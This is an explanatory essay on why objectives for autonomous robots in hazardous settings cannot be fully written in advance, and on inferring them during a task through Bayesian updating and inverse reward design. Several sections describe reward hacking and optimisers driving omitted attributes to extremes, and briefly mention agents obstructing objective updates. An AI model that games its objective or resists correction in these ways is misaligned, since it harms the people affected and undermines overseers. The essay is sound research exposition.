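# Why the goals of autonomous agents in hazardous settings cannot always be written in advance, and how they can be inferred during the task

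## The setting: agents that act in danger under human supervision

Robots and other autonomous machines now work in places that could injure or kill a person, such as damaged nuclear plants, burning warehouses, mines and the surface of the Moon. Someone usually supervises them from a safe distance. An engineer normally writes down what the machine should achieve before it is deployed. This is difficult in dangerous places, because people often find out what a good outcome would be only once the work is under way. Research on goal inference, in artificial intelligence and robotics, tries to address this problem by having the machine estimate what people want from what they write, say and do, and revise the estimate during the task.

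### Terms

An agent is a robot or software system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective. The objective is whatever the agent uses to rank outcomes, such as an end state, a set of constraints, or a reward function. An end state is the condition of the world that should hold when the task is over. A reward function gives each situation a number, and the agent tries to maximize the total. The designer writes or trains the objective before deployment. The supervisor, who may never have met the designer, watches and directs the agent during the task.

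*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes transient goals, which an agent reaches and can then set aside, such as parking a car, from invariant goals, which it must respect the whole time, such as not hitting anyone. An agent needs both, because a car that only had to avoid collisions could meet that goal by never moving.

In a hypothetical case, an explosion has damaged a chemical plant, and a robot goes in to close a leaking valve. The end state is a closed valve. The designer is an engineer at the robot's manufacturer, who wrote the objective months ago. The supervisor is the plant's safety officer, who is in a van at the gate with a video screen and a radio link.

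### The formal model

Most of the mathematics in this field starts from a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether the valve is open. An action a is something the robot can do next. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. These probabilities must account for everything the agent does not control, such as a floor giving way or a person walking into its path.

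The reward is commonly a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the situation, and each w is a weight that sets how much that property counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the task.

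Suppose the designer of the valve robot scores each run on three features: closing the valve adds 100 points, each minute of leaking subtracts 2, and losing the robot subtracts 20. The run ends when the valve is shut or the robot is lost. The main corridor takes 4 minutes, but there is a 10% chance that a weakened stair at the end gives way and the robot is lost. A side passage takes 12 minutes and is safe. The corridor scores 0.9 × (100 − 8) + 0.1 × (−20 − 8) = 80 points on average and the side passage scores 100 − 24 = 76, so the robot takes the corridor. If the designer had instead subtracted 100 points for losing the robot, the corridor's average would fall to 72 and the robot would take the side passage. The building and the odds are the same in both cases, so the change of route comes entirely from a number set months earlier. Any property the designer left off the list of features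 has no effect on the score.

An agent that is unsure of the objective can consider several candidates and give each one a probability. When it observes evidence e, it updates those probabilities using Bayes' rule: P(θ | e) = P(e | θ)P(θ) / P(e), where θ is a candidate objective and P(e) is the sum of P(e | θ)P(θ) over all the candidates. Suppose the robot starts with 0.8 on "stopping the leak matters most" and 0.2 on "finding people matters most". The supervisor then swings the camera towards the locker room, which she would do with probability 0.1 if the leak mattered most and 0.6 if finding people did. The products P(e | θ)P(θ) are 0.08 and 0.12, and dividing each by their sum gives the revised probabilities, called the posterior, of 0.4 and 0.6.

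### What makes a setting hazardous

Here, a setting is hazardous if people may not get the chance to correct a machine's objective and let it try again. Danger to people is the reason for sending a machine, but the lack of second chances, more than that danger, makes its objective hard to get right. If a robot vacuum cleaner has a bad objective, its owner can simply pick it up, adjust it and restart it.

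Mistakes in hazardous settings may be permanent. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, describe a team of four robots in the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran on a purpose-built course. About forty minutes in, one robot slipped on slick rock, fell over and lost track of its position, which ended its run. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022), in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, point out that a failure can also hinder later machines, since robots tend to break down under high radiation and may then block the passage.

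Stopping to ask a human for instructions is not always the safe choice, because time and energy can run out. The contest allowed sixty minutes. On the Moon the limit is energy, and a lunar night lasts about two Earth weeks. Kanjumba (2026) explains in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* that a rover that idles while it waits for instructions drains a battery it cannot recharge until the Sun returns.

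Often the agent cannot reach its supervisor to ask. Crater rims cut a rover off from its relay satellites. In the underground contest, the supervisor tried to steer a robot down stairs by remote control but had to give up because the link kept dropping.

Finally, robots encounter situations that nobody rehearsed. A trap door closed off a corridor just after one of the robots had passed through it. Fog filled a tunnel, and the robots could not plan a path through it. Biggie and colleagues had tested their robots in an experimental mine, a parking garage and a university building, but still concluded that predicting every capability a mission will need is impractical.

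### Who decides what

The objective matters more when the human leaves more to the machine. Supervision can be divided into three levels: a person approves or commands each action, watches and steps in when needed, or sets the goal and leaves the rest to the machine.

The German nuclear industry's emergency organisation, KHG, works at the first level. Chiou and colleagues joined its five-day field exercise in Karlsruhe as trainee operators. Their main task was to drive a robot with a mechanical arm to a mock-up of a contaminated room, pull the door open with a wire loop, find an object the size of an AA battery on the floor, seal it in a shielded container, and drive out. A second robot, with its own operator, followed to provide an outside view. The humans decided everything, down to the angle of the gripper. KHG's robots have no autonomous capabilities, so they are not agents by the definition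 above.

A run took about 65 minutes on average, and two of the three trainees needed help from a team member standing near the robot. Nobody could give that help in a real radiation accident. The researchers attributed most of the difficulty to the demands on the operator's attention. Three trainees are a very small sample, but the researchers cite much earlier fieldwork that found the same thing.

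Most firefighting robots are also at this level. The Los Angeles department's tracked water cannon, the RS3, is remotely operated and has a video feed (LAFD, 2020). Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* reports that the operator is about 900 feet away and sees through four cameras. 24horas' *Así funciona el robot que debuta y se suma a Bomberos* (2026) reports that the robot Chile's fire service introduced in September 2026 also runs by remote control. In Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), Richard Diede says Los Angeles sees the robots' greatest value in keeping crews out of places they might not survive.

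The underground contest is an example of the second level. The rules allowed one human supervisor for the fleet of two wheeled and two four-legged robots. The robots chose their own routes, avoided drop-offs, and decided when to turn back into radio range and which should wait when two met. The supervisor launched them, watched the video, and took over the driving five times in the hour. Two of those interventions changed the result. In one, the supervisor steered a robot through a narrow cave corridor, which led to two finds. In the other, the supervisor spent almost ten minutes driving another robot through the fog, after which it explored on its own and reported six more.

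One decision stayed at the first level throughout. The team had 40 attempts to report 40 hidden objects, so the robots only proposed finds, and the supervisor checked each one before submitting it. The level of human involvement can therefore differ between decisions, even for the same robot. Chiou and colleagues want to go further with what they call variable autonomy, where the operator and robot pass control back and forth during the task. The robot might drive itself while the operator studies the scene, then hand over control for the delicate work. A human supervisor can still miss things. The team scored 18 of the 40 objects and came third (the best team scored 23), and Biggie and colleagues blame overload for three objects that the supervisor missed although the information had reached the screen.

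These robots also carried a written objective that looks a lot like the formula above. Their mission software held a list of aims, such as finding objects or extending the radio network, each with a weight for its importance to the mission. Simple yes-or-no tests switched each aim on or off. One test came out positive when a robot had three unreported finds, or had explored for five minutes with at least one. For each thing the robot could do next, the software added up the weights of the active aims it would serve:

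score of a behaviour = sum of wⱼ over the active aims j that it serves

The robot then carried out the behaviour with the best score. This method is simpler than a full Markov decision process because it ranks what to do now without adding up expected future rewards, but its weights play the same role as the rewards in that process. The supervisor could adjust some settings, including how long a robot could explore before reporting.

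Everyone in the contest knew that each correct report earned one point and that nothing else would decide the ranking. This helped the designers a great deal, because they could tune their weights against a known target, which people running a real search underground do not have.

At the third level the human supplies only the goal. NASA's CADRE mission will send three small rovers to the Moon's Reiner Gamma region. "You only tell them the high-level goal," the mission's principal investigator, Jean-Pierre de la Croix, says in Popular Science's *NASA gears up to send a trio of rovers to the moon*. *Multi-Robot Cooperative Autonomy on the Moon* (Rabideau, Russino and colleagues, 2025) explains that people on Earth send a list of high-level tasks and mark the regions of interest. The rovers and their base station then elect a leader, preferring one well within its temperature and power limits,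 and the leader plans for all of them. If any rover breaks a limit or fails a task, the leader stops the whole team and draws up a new plan.

Kanjumba writes that the rovers replanned as a group around unexpected obstacles in ground tests, but they have not yet done so on the Moon. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that they had not yet flown as of mid-November 2026, and Astrospace.it's *La missione IM-3 di Intuitive Machines porterà sulla Luna un nuovo retroriflettore* gives 2027 as the new date for the flight.

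An operator who controls a machine's every movement never has to write the goal down. She keeps it in mind, and if she notices something odd on the floor, she steers around it. Once the machine chooses its own actions, the written objective has to replace her judgement, especially where the communication link fails and she cannot correct the machine.

### Commander's intent

Armies faced this problem long before robots existed. An officer who sends a unit out of contact cannot foresee what it will encounter, and detailed orders become outdated. The usual remedy is commander's intent, in which the commander states the desired end state and a few key tasks, and lets subordinates choose the means when the original plan fails. According to US Army doctrine, this intent "provides a unifying idea that allows decentralized execution".

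Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, proposes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that drones should carry a version of it. His example is a reconnaissance drone whose link to its operator is jammed. The drone then follows key tasks stored before launch. It visits the listed areas in order and compares its camera images with a list of targets. When it finds a target, it estimates the coordinates, then flies back towards the point where the link broke until it can transmit. The operator then repeats the intent or gives the drone a new one.

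Corbett says that the pieces exist, though no single military drone combines them. The harder problem is that his approach leaves out part of the commander's intent. He concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of an intent to turn into machine instructions, but a list of tasks is close to the kind of order that commander's intent was meant to replace. Soldiers can improvise from a one-line end state because they share years of training with the commander who wrote it, and can usually guess what he would say about a case he never mentioned. A drone with a target list has no basis for such a guess, so to follow the intent fully it would need some way to work out what the commander wanted beyond what he wrote.

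### The spill and the missing worker

In the chemical plant, the robot is halfway to the valve when its camera shows a wet patch right across the corridor. Nobody foresaw a spill there. It could be water from the sprinklers, or a solvent that the robot's tracks would carry through the rest of the building. Better sensors might identify the liquid, but the robot still would not know how much the people outside mind contamination compared with five more minutes of leaking gas. The designer wrote nothing about this part of the goal, and the supervisor may not have thought about it until she sees the picture.

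Then the roll call at the gate comes up one worker short. He may be lying somewhere inside, or he may have gone home without signing out. Closing the valve first would lower the gas concentration for everyone, including him. If the robot searches first, it might reach him while he is still alive, but the leak would continue. The robot cannot do both at once, so its goals conflict, and an objective that only specifies closing the valve does not help it choose between them.

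Fire departments avoid some of this by choosing carefully when to send the robot. Los Angeles fire captain Eric Scott described the right conditions for the RS3 as a building that might collapse with nobody inside who needs rescuing, Route Fifty (2020) reported. Those conditions remove the most painful conflict before the robot enters. The same conditions seemed to hold when the robot entered the plant, but ten minutes later the roll call showed that a worker was missing. The order to close the valve was good when the supervisor gave it. Since then the goal has changed, and the robot has used part of its battery and driven away from the rooms where the worker is most likely to be.

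## Why an objective written in advance is incomplete

The engineer who wrote the valve robot's objective need not have been careless. He could have listed everything that mattered in every accident he could picture, run the robot through each one, and adjusted the weights until it behaved well. The wet patch and the missing worker could still have been absent from his list. The argument that gaps like this will keep turning up, however good the engineer, has four steps:

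1. A designer can check an objective only against a finite set of imagined situations.
2. Many different objectives give the same behaviour in those situations and different behaviour elsewhere.
3. Hazardous settings supply the "elsewhere".
4. An agent that optimises hard exploits the difference, at the expense of whatever the designer left out.

If all four are true, good behaviour in the designer's checks is weak evidence that the agent will behave well on the job. All four seem plausible, but each needs qualifications that limit the conclusion.

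### What a designer can check

A reward function applies to every situation, including those nobody has thought of. But the designer's evidence for trusting it comes only from the cases he has checked, on paper or in a simulator, in which the robot did the right thing.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell that shows how much a check can miss. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. On the real hardware, the algorithm turned the circuit board's printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. On a simplified model of the board, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator, because the model contained only the features people thought relevant and nobody had thought to include radio reception.

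A mathematical proof can check infinitely many states at once, rather than one case at a time. But they are states of a model, and the designer decided what went into it. So even with a proof, checking is limited to the kinds of situation the designer can imagine.

### Different objectives, same behaviour

A test can reveal very little about an objective, as the valve robot's scores show. If L is the penalty for losing the robot, the corridor scores 82 − 0.1L on average and the side passage scores 76, so the robot takes the corridor whenever L is below 60. A designer who tests only in this building therefore cannot tell a penalty of 20 from a penalty of 50. The two penalties lead to different routes in a building where the side passage takes 11 minutes instead of 12. There the side passage scores 78, while the corridor scores 80 with the smaller penalty and 77 with the larger one.

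Omitted features are a worse problem because tests may not reveal them. If every test building is dry, the amount of solvent carried through the building is zero in every run. Any weight on that amount, including zero, then gives the same scores, so more tests in dry buildings will not help.

Objectives that a machine learns from examples have the same weakness. Soares retells an old parable about a program trained to pick out photographs of woods with hidden tanks. It did very well on photographs held back from training, then failed on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, and the program had learned to recognise brightness.

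The designer can use what he already knows, such as that robots cost money and solvents are hazardous, to choose among the objectives that pass the tests. But the tests don't determine a single objective, and whether he chooses badly depends on what the robot encounters.

### Which surprises matter

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainties, for which designers have some evidence, from unknowns, for which they have none. They write about robots that keep learning after deployment, whose designers do not know what the robots will learn, where people will use them, or how the robots will change those places. They argue that simulated scenarios are a risky guide because nobody knows how likely each one is.

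*Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) reports that current methods for deploying search drones need nearly continuous human supervision. Much of that supervision is guidance and operation, so it does not prove that the goals keep changing. But Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) built a system to align a drone's search priorities with its operator's and evaluated it with ten public-safety experts, which suggests that a fixed list of priorities is not enough for search and rescue.

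Many surprises in hazardous settings, however, do not change the objective. The trap door and the fog in the underground contest did not affect the scoring, so a better planner could have dealt with both using the same objective. The missing worker does change the objective, because his absence changes what the people outside want. Only surprises like this, or ones that expose a badly chosen weight, count against writing the objective in advance.

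### Incomplete contracts

Employers face a similar problem when they hire someone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world, but economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

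The reasons contracts are incomplete also apply quite well to robots. People cannot think of everything, and thinking of more things takes time and money. Some goals stay out of a reward function because no known technique can teach them to a machine, much as contracts leave out matters that no court could verify. The parties to a contract may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. For the valve robot, this would mean leaving the trade-off between gas and contamination open until somebody can see the spill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

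Human contracts are incomplete too, but they work because law and custom supply terms that the written agreement leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but she knows that if she broke one she might lose money, her job or her reputation, and she might also feel ashamed. The robot, like Corbett's drone with its target list, has only its written terms.

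A general rule such as "change as little as possible" will not replace these implied terms. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, which would matter far more than the vase, but the vase might also be sacred to those patients.

Research on the economics of contracts also gives a reason not to fix the problem by scoring more precisely. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may teach to the test and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better by weakening the reward for the measurable task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where a strong reward for speed can reduce courtesy to other drivers, which is hard to reward.

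The comparison with contracts is imperfect because a worker has interests of her own that the contract must overcome, while a robot starts with only the objective its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that once the written objective differs from the intended one, the robot and the human have different goals anyway. Timing is a bigger difference in hazardous work. A court can fill a gap in a contract afterwards and award damages, but no later ruling will help a worker who died while the robot was closing a valve, so any renegotiation has to happen during the task.

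### What happens to the things left out

Leaving something out of an objective can be harmful because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell says in a passage quoted by Soares, an optimiser will often set the missing variables "to extreme values" rather than leave them alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this observation into a theorem.

Their model describes the world by L attributes that people care about, where more of each is better. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C increases with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The written objective depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the agent keeps increasing its score on that objective towards the highest attainable value.

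The first proof shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the agent's score, so the world would not have settled.

The main theorem is that, for any level of value u, however bad, optimising the written objective eventually brings the true value down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The loss might be tolerable if the floors were high. The theorem holds for every incomplete objective of this kind exactly when, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing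 returns, together with some technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

In an invented example, x measures how well the robot controls the leak and y measures how clean the building stays. The scores must satisfy x + y ≤ 0, so at the limit, raising one by a unit requires lowering the other by a unit. The true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), which is very low if either score is very low, but the written objective contains only x.

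| Leak control x | Cleanliness y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, so a designer who stopped testing at x = 0 would see no problem. After that the score keeps rising while the true value falls. The final result depends heavily on how low cleanliness can go. If it could not drop below −1, the robot would finish at about −3.1, which is still much better than where it started.

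Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but score only the first two. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers score.

The theorem describes optimisation without end, so it may apply less to a robot with an hour's work to do. One that closes a valve and stops may never reach the point where further optimisation does harm. But a robot can quickly do harm as severe as a death or a permanently contaminated site.

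Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a related result that does not need endless optimisation. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. If wᵢ is the true importance of a dimension and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the weights were:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension the evaluation covers
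- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension it does not cover

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives behaviour. If λ is 0.5 and all the original weights are 1, a covered dimension keeps its weight of 1 and an uncovered one drops to 0.5, so effort shifts towards the covered dimensions. The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, which may be too small to matter when λ is close to zero.

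Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as agents gain tools, because tools interact. They assume that T tools give at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions to evaluate, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If half of the pairs interact, four tools give at least 7 dimensions and twenty give at least 115. A designer who writes one check per tool would then cover at most 57% of the dimensions with four tools and 17% with twenty. Designers could keep up if their spending on evaluation grew with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang think is unusual. The objective of a robot that only turns valves is therefore much easier to specify than that of a robot that can also cut, carry and dig.

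### Why updating the objective helps

The omitted-attribute theorem assumes the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop that assumption by letting the human observe the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off.

The human's choice depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the change in value per unit of resource moved into an attribute. In the invented case, the sensitivities are e^(−x) for leak control and e^(−y) for cleanliness. They start at about 7.4 and 0.14, so an objective that contains only leak control works for now. At x = 0 and y = 0 they are equal, and the supervisor should stop the robot there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the objective always contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, a higher score means a higher true value, as long as the world stays close to the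 state in which the human chose the objective. The human can then proceed in small steps, choosing a new objective for each. Every objective is still incomplete, but the human replaces it before the omission does much harm.

The guarantee requires the robot to be efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something on a listed one. Without that assumption, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and it must not obstruct updates to its objective. Radio failures undermine the condition on speed, because a robot that loses contact for twenty minutes keeps the same objective for that time unless it can revise the objective from what it already knows.

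Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute its objective doesn't mention. In their model, this prevents the loss even without updates to the objective, and combining it with updates leads to the best possible state. In practice, the robot would have to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed, which is close to the original problem.

### False beliefs about the robot or the world

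Besides leaving something out, a designer who knows exactly what he wants can still get a reward wrong because he is mistaken about what the robot can do or how the world works.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example with three states and two switches. The robot begins in a start state. One switch takes it to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and it can do nothing more in either. The supervisor wants the robot to reach the safe state and believes that the left switch leads there, but in fact the right one does.

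Suppose a person gives a robot a reward of r(left) for pressing the left switch and r(right) for pressing the right one. She believes the robot will reach the safe state only if r(left) > r(right), so she will accept only rewards that meet that condition. In fact, the robot reaches the safe state only if r(right) > r(left), so every reward she would accept sends it to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that is right in both the human's and the robot's models of the task.

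The example depends on the reward being attached to the switches. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, a robot that knew how the switches were wired would press the right one, and her mistake would do no harm. This is a good reason to specify outcomes instead of methods where possible, as commander's intent does.

People who specify outcomes can still leave out requirements because they wrongly believe the robot cannot violate them. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention a user who never forbids a robot to jump onto the table because she assumes it can't. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues describe the corresponding error, in which a user never asks for a behaviour because they wrongly believe it is guaranteed.

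An earlier paper, *Goal Alignment* (2023), by Mechergui and Sreedharan, defines the resulting failure for tasks with a definite end state. Let G_H be the set of facts the human asks for and G* the set she really wants. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan, a sequence of actions the robot can carry out from its actual starting point, whose final state contains everything in G_H but not everything in G*. For the valve robot, G_H contains only "valve closed", while G* also contains "no solvent outside the corridor". If the robot drives through the spill and closes the valve, it achieves G_H but not G*.

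This definition is strict because one bad plan makes a goal misaligned, even if the robot would never choose that plan. Most everyday requests are therefore probably misaligned. It is more useful to ask whether the robot's planner favours the bad plan. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cup of tea, and the planner favours the plan that uses the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

Asking the user "is that all you need?" does not reveal the missing requirement. She did not mention that tea requires water because she cannot picture anyone making it without water, and for the same reason she would not think to add it when asked.

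Mechergui and Sreedharan's 2024 paper tests more specific questions. In simulated grid worlds, the human had false beliefs about features such as obstacles, doors or a movable walkway. The program worked out which places the human might want the robot to visit or avoid, given those beliefs, and asked about individual places only when it could not satisfy every possibility. It needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and its method guarantees that the final plan violates none of the human's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of the intended one, asked no questions and violated between about 1 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison somewhat favors the questioning method, because the program already had an accurate description of the human's beliefs and always received correct answers.

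### The case for full specification in advance

One good engineering response to this problem is to specify only hard constraints, such as never hitting anyone, rather than everything people value, and then prove that the robot respects them. This works well for physical safety. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain that physical safety means staying out of a defined set of unsafe states, and that methods built on this idea give strong assurances for autonomous vehicles, drones, legged robots and spacecraft.

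Constraints are hard to write in advance when they depend on what things are and what they are for. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of not leaving a blanket on a space heater and not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. Some also depend on circumstances. For example, cutting a building's power is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Soares adds that prohibiting one way of reaching a bad outcome does not change what the agent is trying to maximise, so the agent takes the nearest way still available. Constraints can also conflict with each other, and they do not give a robot a reason to close the valve.

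Another reply is to train and test agents on far more scenarios. Suppose there are 1,000 different surprises, each occurring in one mission out of 10,000, and never two at once. One mission in ten will then contain a surprise. Testing 1,000 simulated missions will reveal only about 95 of the surprises, and fixing those lowers the risk from 10% to about 9%. But about 23,000 simulated missions, which is not an unreasonable number, would reveal nine-tenths of the surprises. By this estimate, more testing is well worth the money.

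But this approach assumes that the simulator can produce the surprises, which means someone must have put the spill into it. Someone also has to judge whether the robot's response was good. Real data would avoid the first problem, but Sinha and colleagues point out that collecting it may endanger people and robots. There is also a theoretical limit. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves that the number of examples sampling needs can grow exponentially with the number of possible situations, if the important difference lies in a rare enough one. He constructs this worst case deliberately, and ordinary tasks may need far fewer examples. He recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous instead of trying to cover everything evenly.

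The most serious reply today is that large language models already have the common sense that written objectives lack. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that turning an intention into numbers always loses something, that ordinary language preserves the intention, and that a language model can write rewards covering aspects an engineer might overlook. This is a good answer to the vase example. A model trained on enough text about people will have learned that they dislike having their belongings broken, which is the kind of implied term that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to be able to supply.

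There is some evidence that guidance from a language model helps agents adapt to new instructions. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) compared teams of agents with and without this guidance. When a human sent a new instruction in plain language, the guided teams adjusted their strategy within a few steps about 70–72% of the time, against around 50% for the others. That is a large improvement, but the guided teams still didn't respond promptly to more than a quarter of the instructions, which is a lot in a search for survivors.

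In a debate attached to *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a LessWrong post on Nayebi's results, one side argued that such training does not get around the theoretical limits, because the model still has to acquire the information about human values at some stage. The other side replied that training data contains an enormous amount of information, around 10¹⁵ bits, and that some of it takes very little effort to acquire. Both points seem right. Developers have already done the work of acquiring much of what a robot needs to know about people in general, and the valve robot's designer can use it with almost no extra work.

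A robot with common sense can know that solvent is harmful and that a missing worker matters enormously, but it still lacks knowledge of the particular case. It does not know how likely the worker is to have gone home, or how the safety officer would weigh a slim chance of finding him against ten more minutes of gas. She may not know this herself until she has spoken to his shift partner. A robot may also understand an intention and fail to act on it, as Soares argued in 2015. Sinha and colleagues still count robots that produce a sensible plan and then do something else among the problems to solve.

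A language model that reads the supervisor's messages and changes the plan during the mission no longer relies on an objective written in advance. This use of a language model is one of the more promising ways to update the objective.

### Where writing it in advance works

The argument shows only that a designer sometimes cannot write an adequate objective in advance. Van Lier and colleagues go further and call full alignment with human values impossible, because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, values change, and designers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity. They have in mind robots that learn without a fixed end point and work throughout society, whereas a machine with one job in one place needs much less than full alignment.

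By contrast, a driverless underground train follows predetermined sequences of actions, and its rules allow no deviation. The track is closed to other traffic, the stops are fixed, and the operator decides what may enter the system. The train works partly because it has very little left to decide, which also means it barely counts as an agent.

Some real agents also work in closed settings. The underground contest was closed in this sense because its scoring was fixed, even though it held physical surprises. A box-carrying robot in a locked cage will never encounter a vase. Having few objectives also helps. Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the communication needed for people and machines to agree grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives. An incomplete objective may also be adequate where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as with the robot vacuum cleaner.

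The chemical plant was probably a fairly closed setting on the day before the explosion. The floors were dry, the stairs were sound and the supervisors knew who was in the building. The engineer's objective might well have been good enough for a routine valve closure that day.

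## Treating the written objective as evidence of what was meant

The engineer wrote the valve robot's objective with an undamaged plant in mind, and the robot can use that fact. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer was considering. The agent can learn something from a weight in that function if the weight affected which actions were best in those situations. Otherwise, it should stay unsure what weight the designer would want, even though the written objective contains a definite number.

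People interpret ordinary speech similarly. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In the same way, if the engineer had cared a great deal about losing the robot, he would have raised the penalty when he saw it taking risks in his test building. He also didn't mention solvent, but that is much weaker evidence that he didn't care about it, because no test gave him a reason to mention it.

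### What the designer's choice reveals

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour he wants in the situations he has in mind. There is some evidence that designers work like this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

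To state the assumption formally, let w̃ be the written weights, w* the intended weights, and M̃ the training environment, meaning the model of the world that the designer had in mind. A robot that follows w̃ in M̃ will accumulate a certain average total of each feature, and φ̃ is the list of those totals. Multiplying each total by its intended weight and adding up gives w*·φ̃, the expected true reward of the resulting behaviour. The likelihood is then:

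P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The number β measures the designer's skill. If it is zero, he picks a reward function at random, and if it is very large, he almost always picks the best one. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to the posterior over candidate weights w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the agent gave the candidate beforehand. Z(w) is a normalising constant, the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over every reward function the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the feature totals each would have produced.

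Suppose the valve robot's engineer could set the penalty for losing the robot at either 20, which sends it down the corridor, or 100, which sends it through the side passage, and he wrote 20. The robot considers three possible values for the penalty he intended, equally likely at first, and assumes β is 0.5.

| Intended penalty | Corridor's true score | Side passage's true score | Chance he writes 20 | Posterior |
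|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 76 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 77 | 76 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 72 | 76 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The robot can be fairly confident that the engineer did not mean 100. But 50 is still a serious possibility, because an engineer who meant 50 would also have been content with the robot taking the corridor.

### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Each chance in the fourth column is exp(0.5 × corridor score) divided by Z(w), which here has only two terms. Dividing by Z(w) cancels any points that a candidate adds equally to every route. Without that division, a candidate that added 1,000 points to every route would seem overwhelmingly likely, although it would lead to the same routes as before.

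A real designer could have written any of infinitely many reward functions, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find out what behaviour each would have produced. Z(w) also differs between candidates, so the agent cannot ignore it as a common factor.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One takes a limited random sample of reward functions, plans for each and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate itself in the sample. The other replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over trajectories ξ, the paths the robot could take:

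Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

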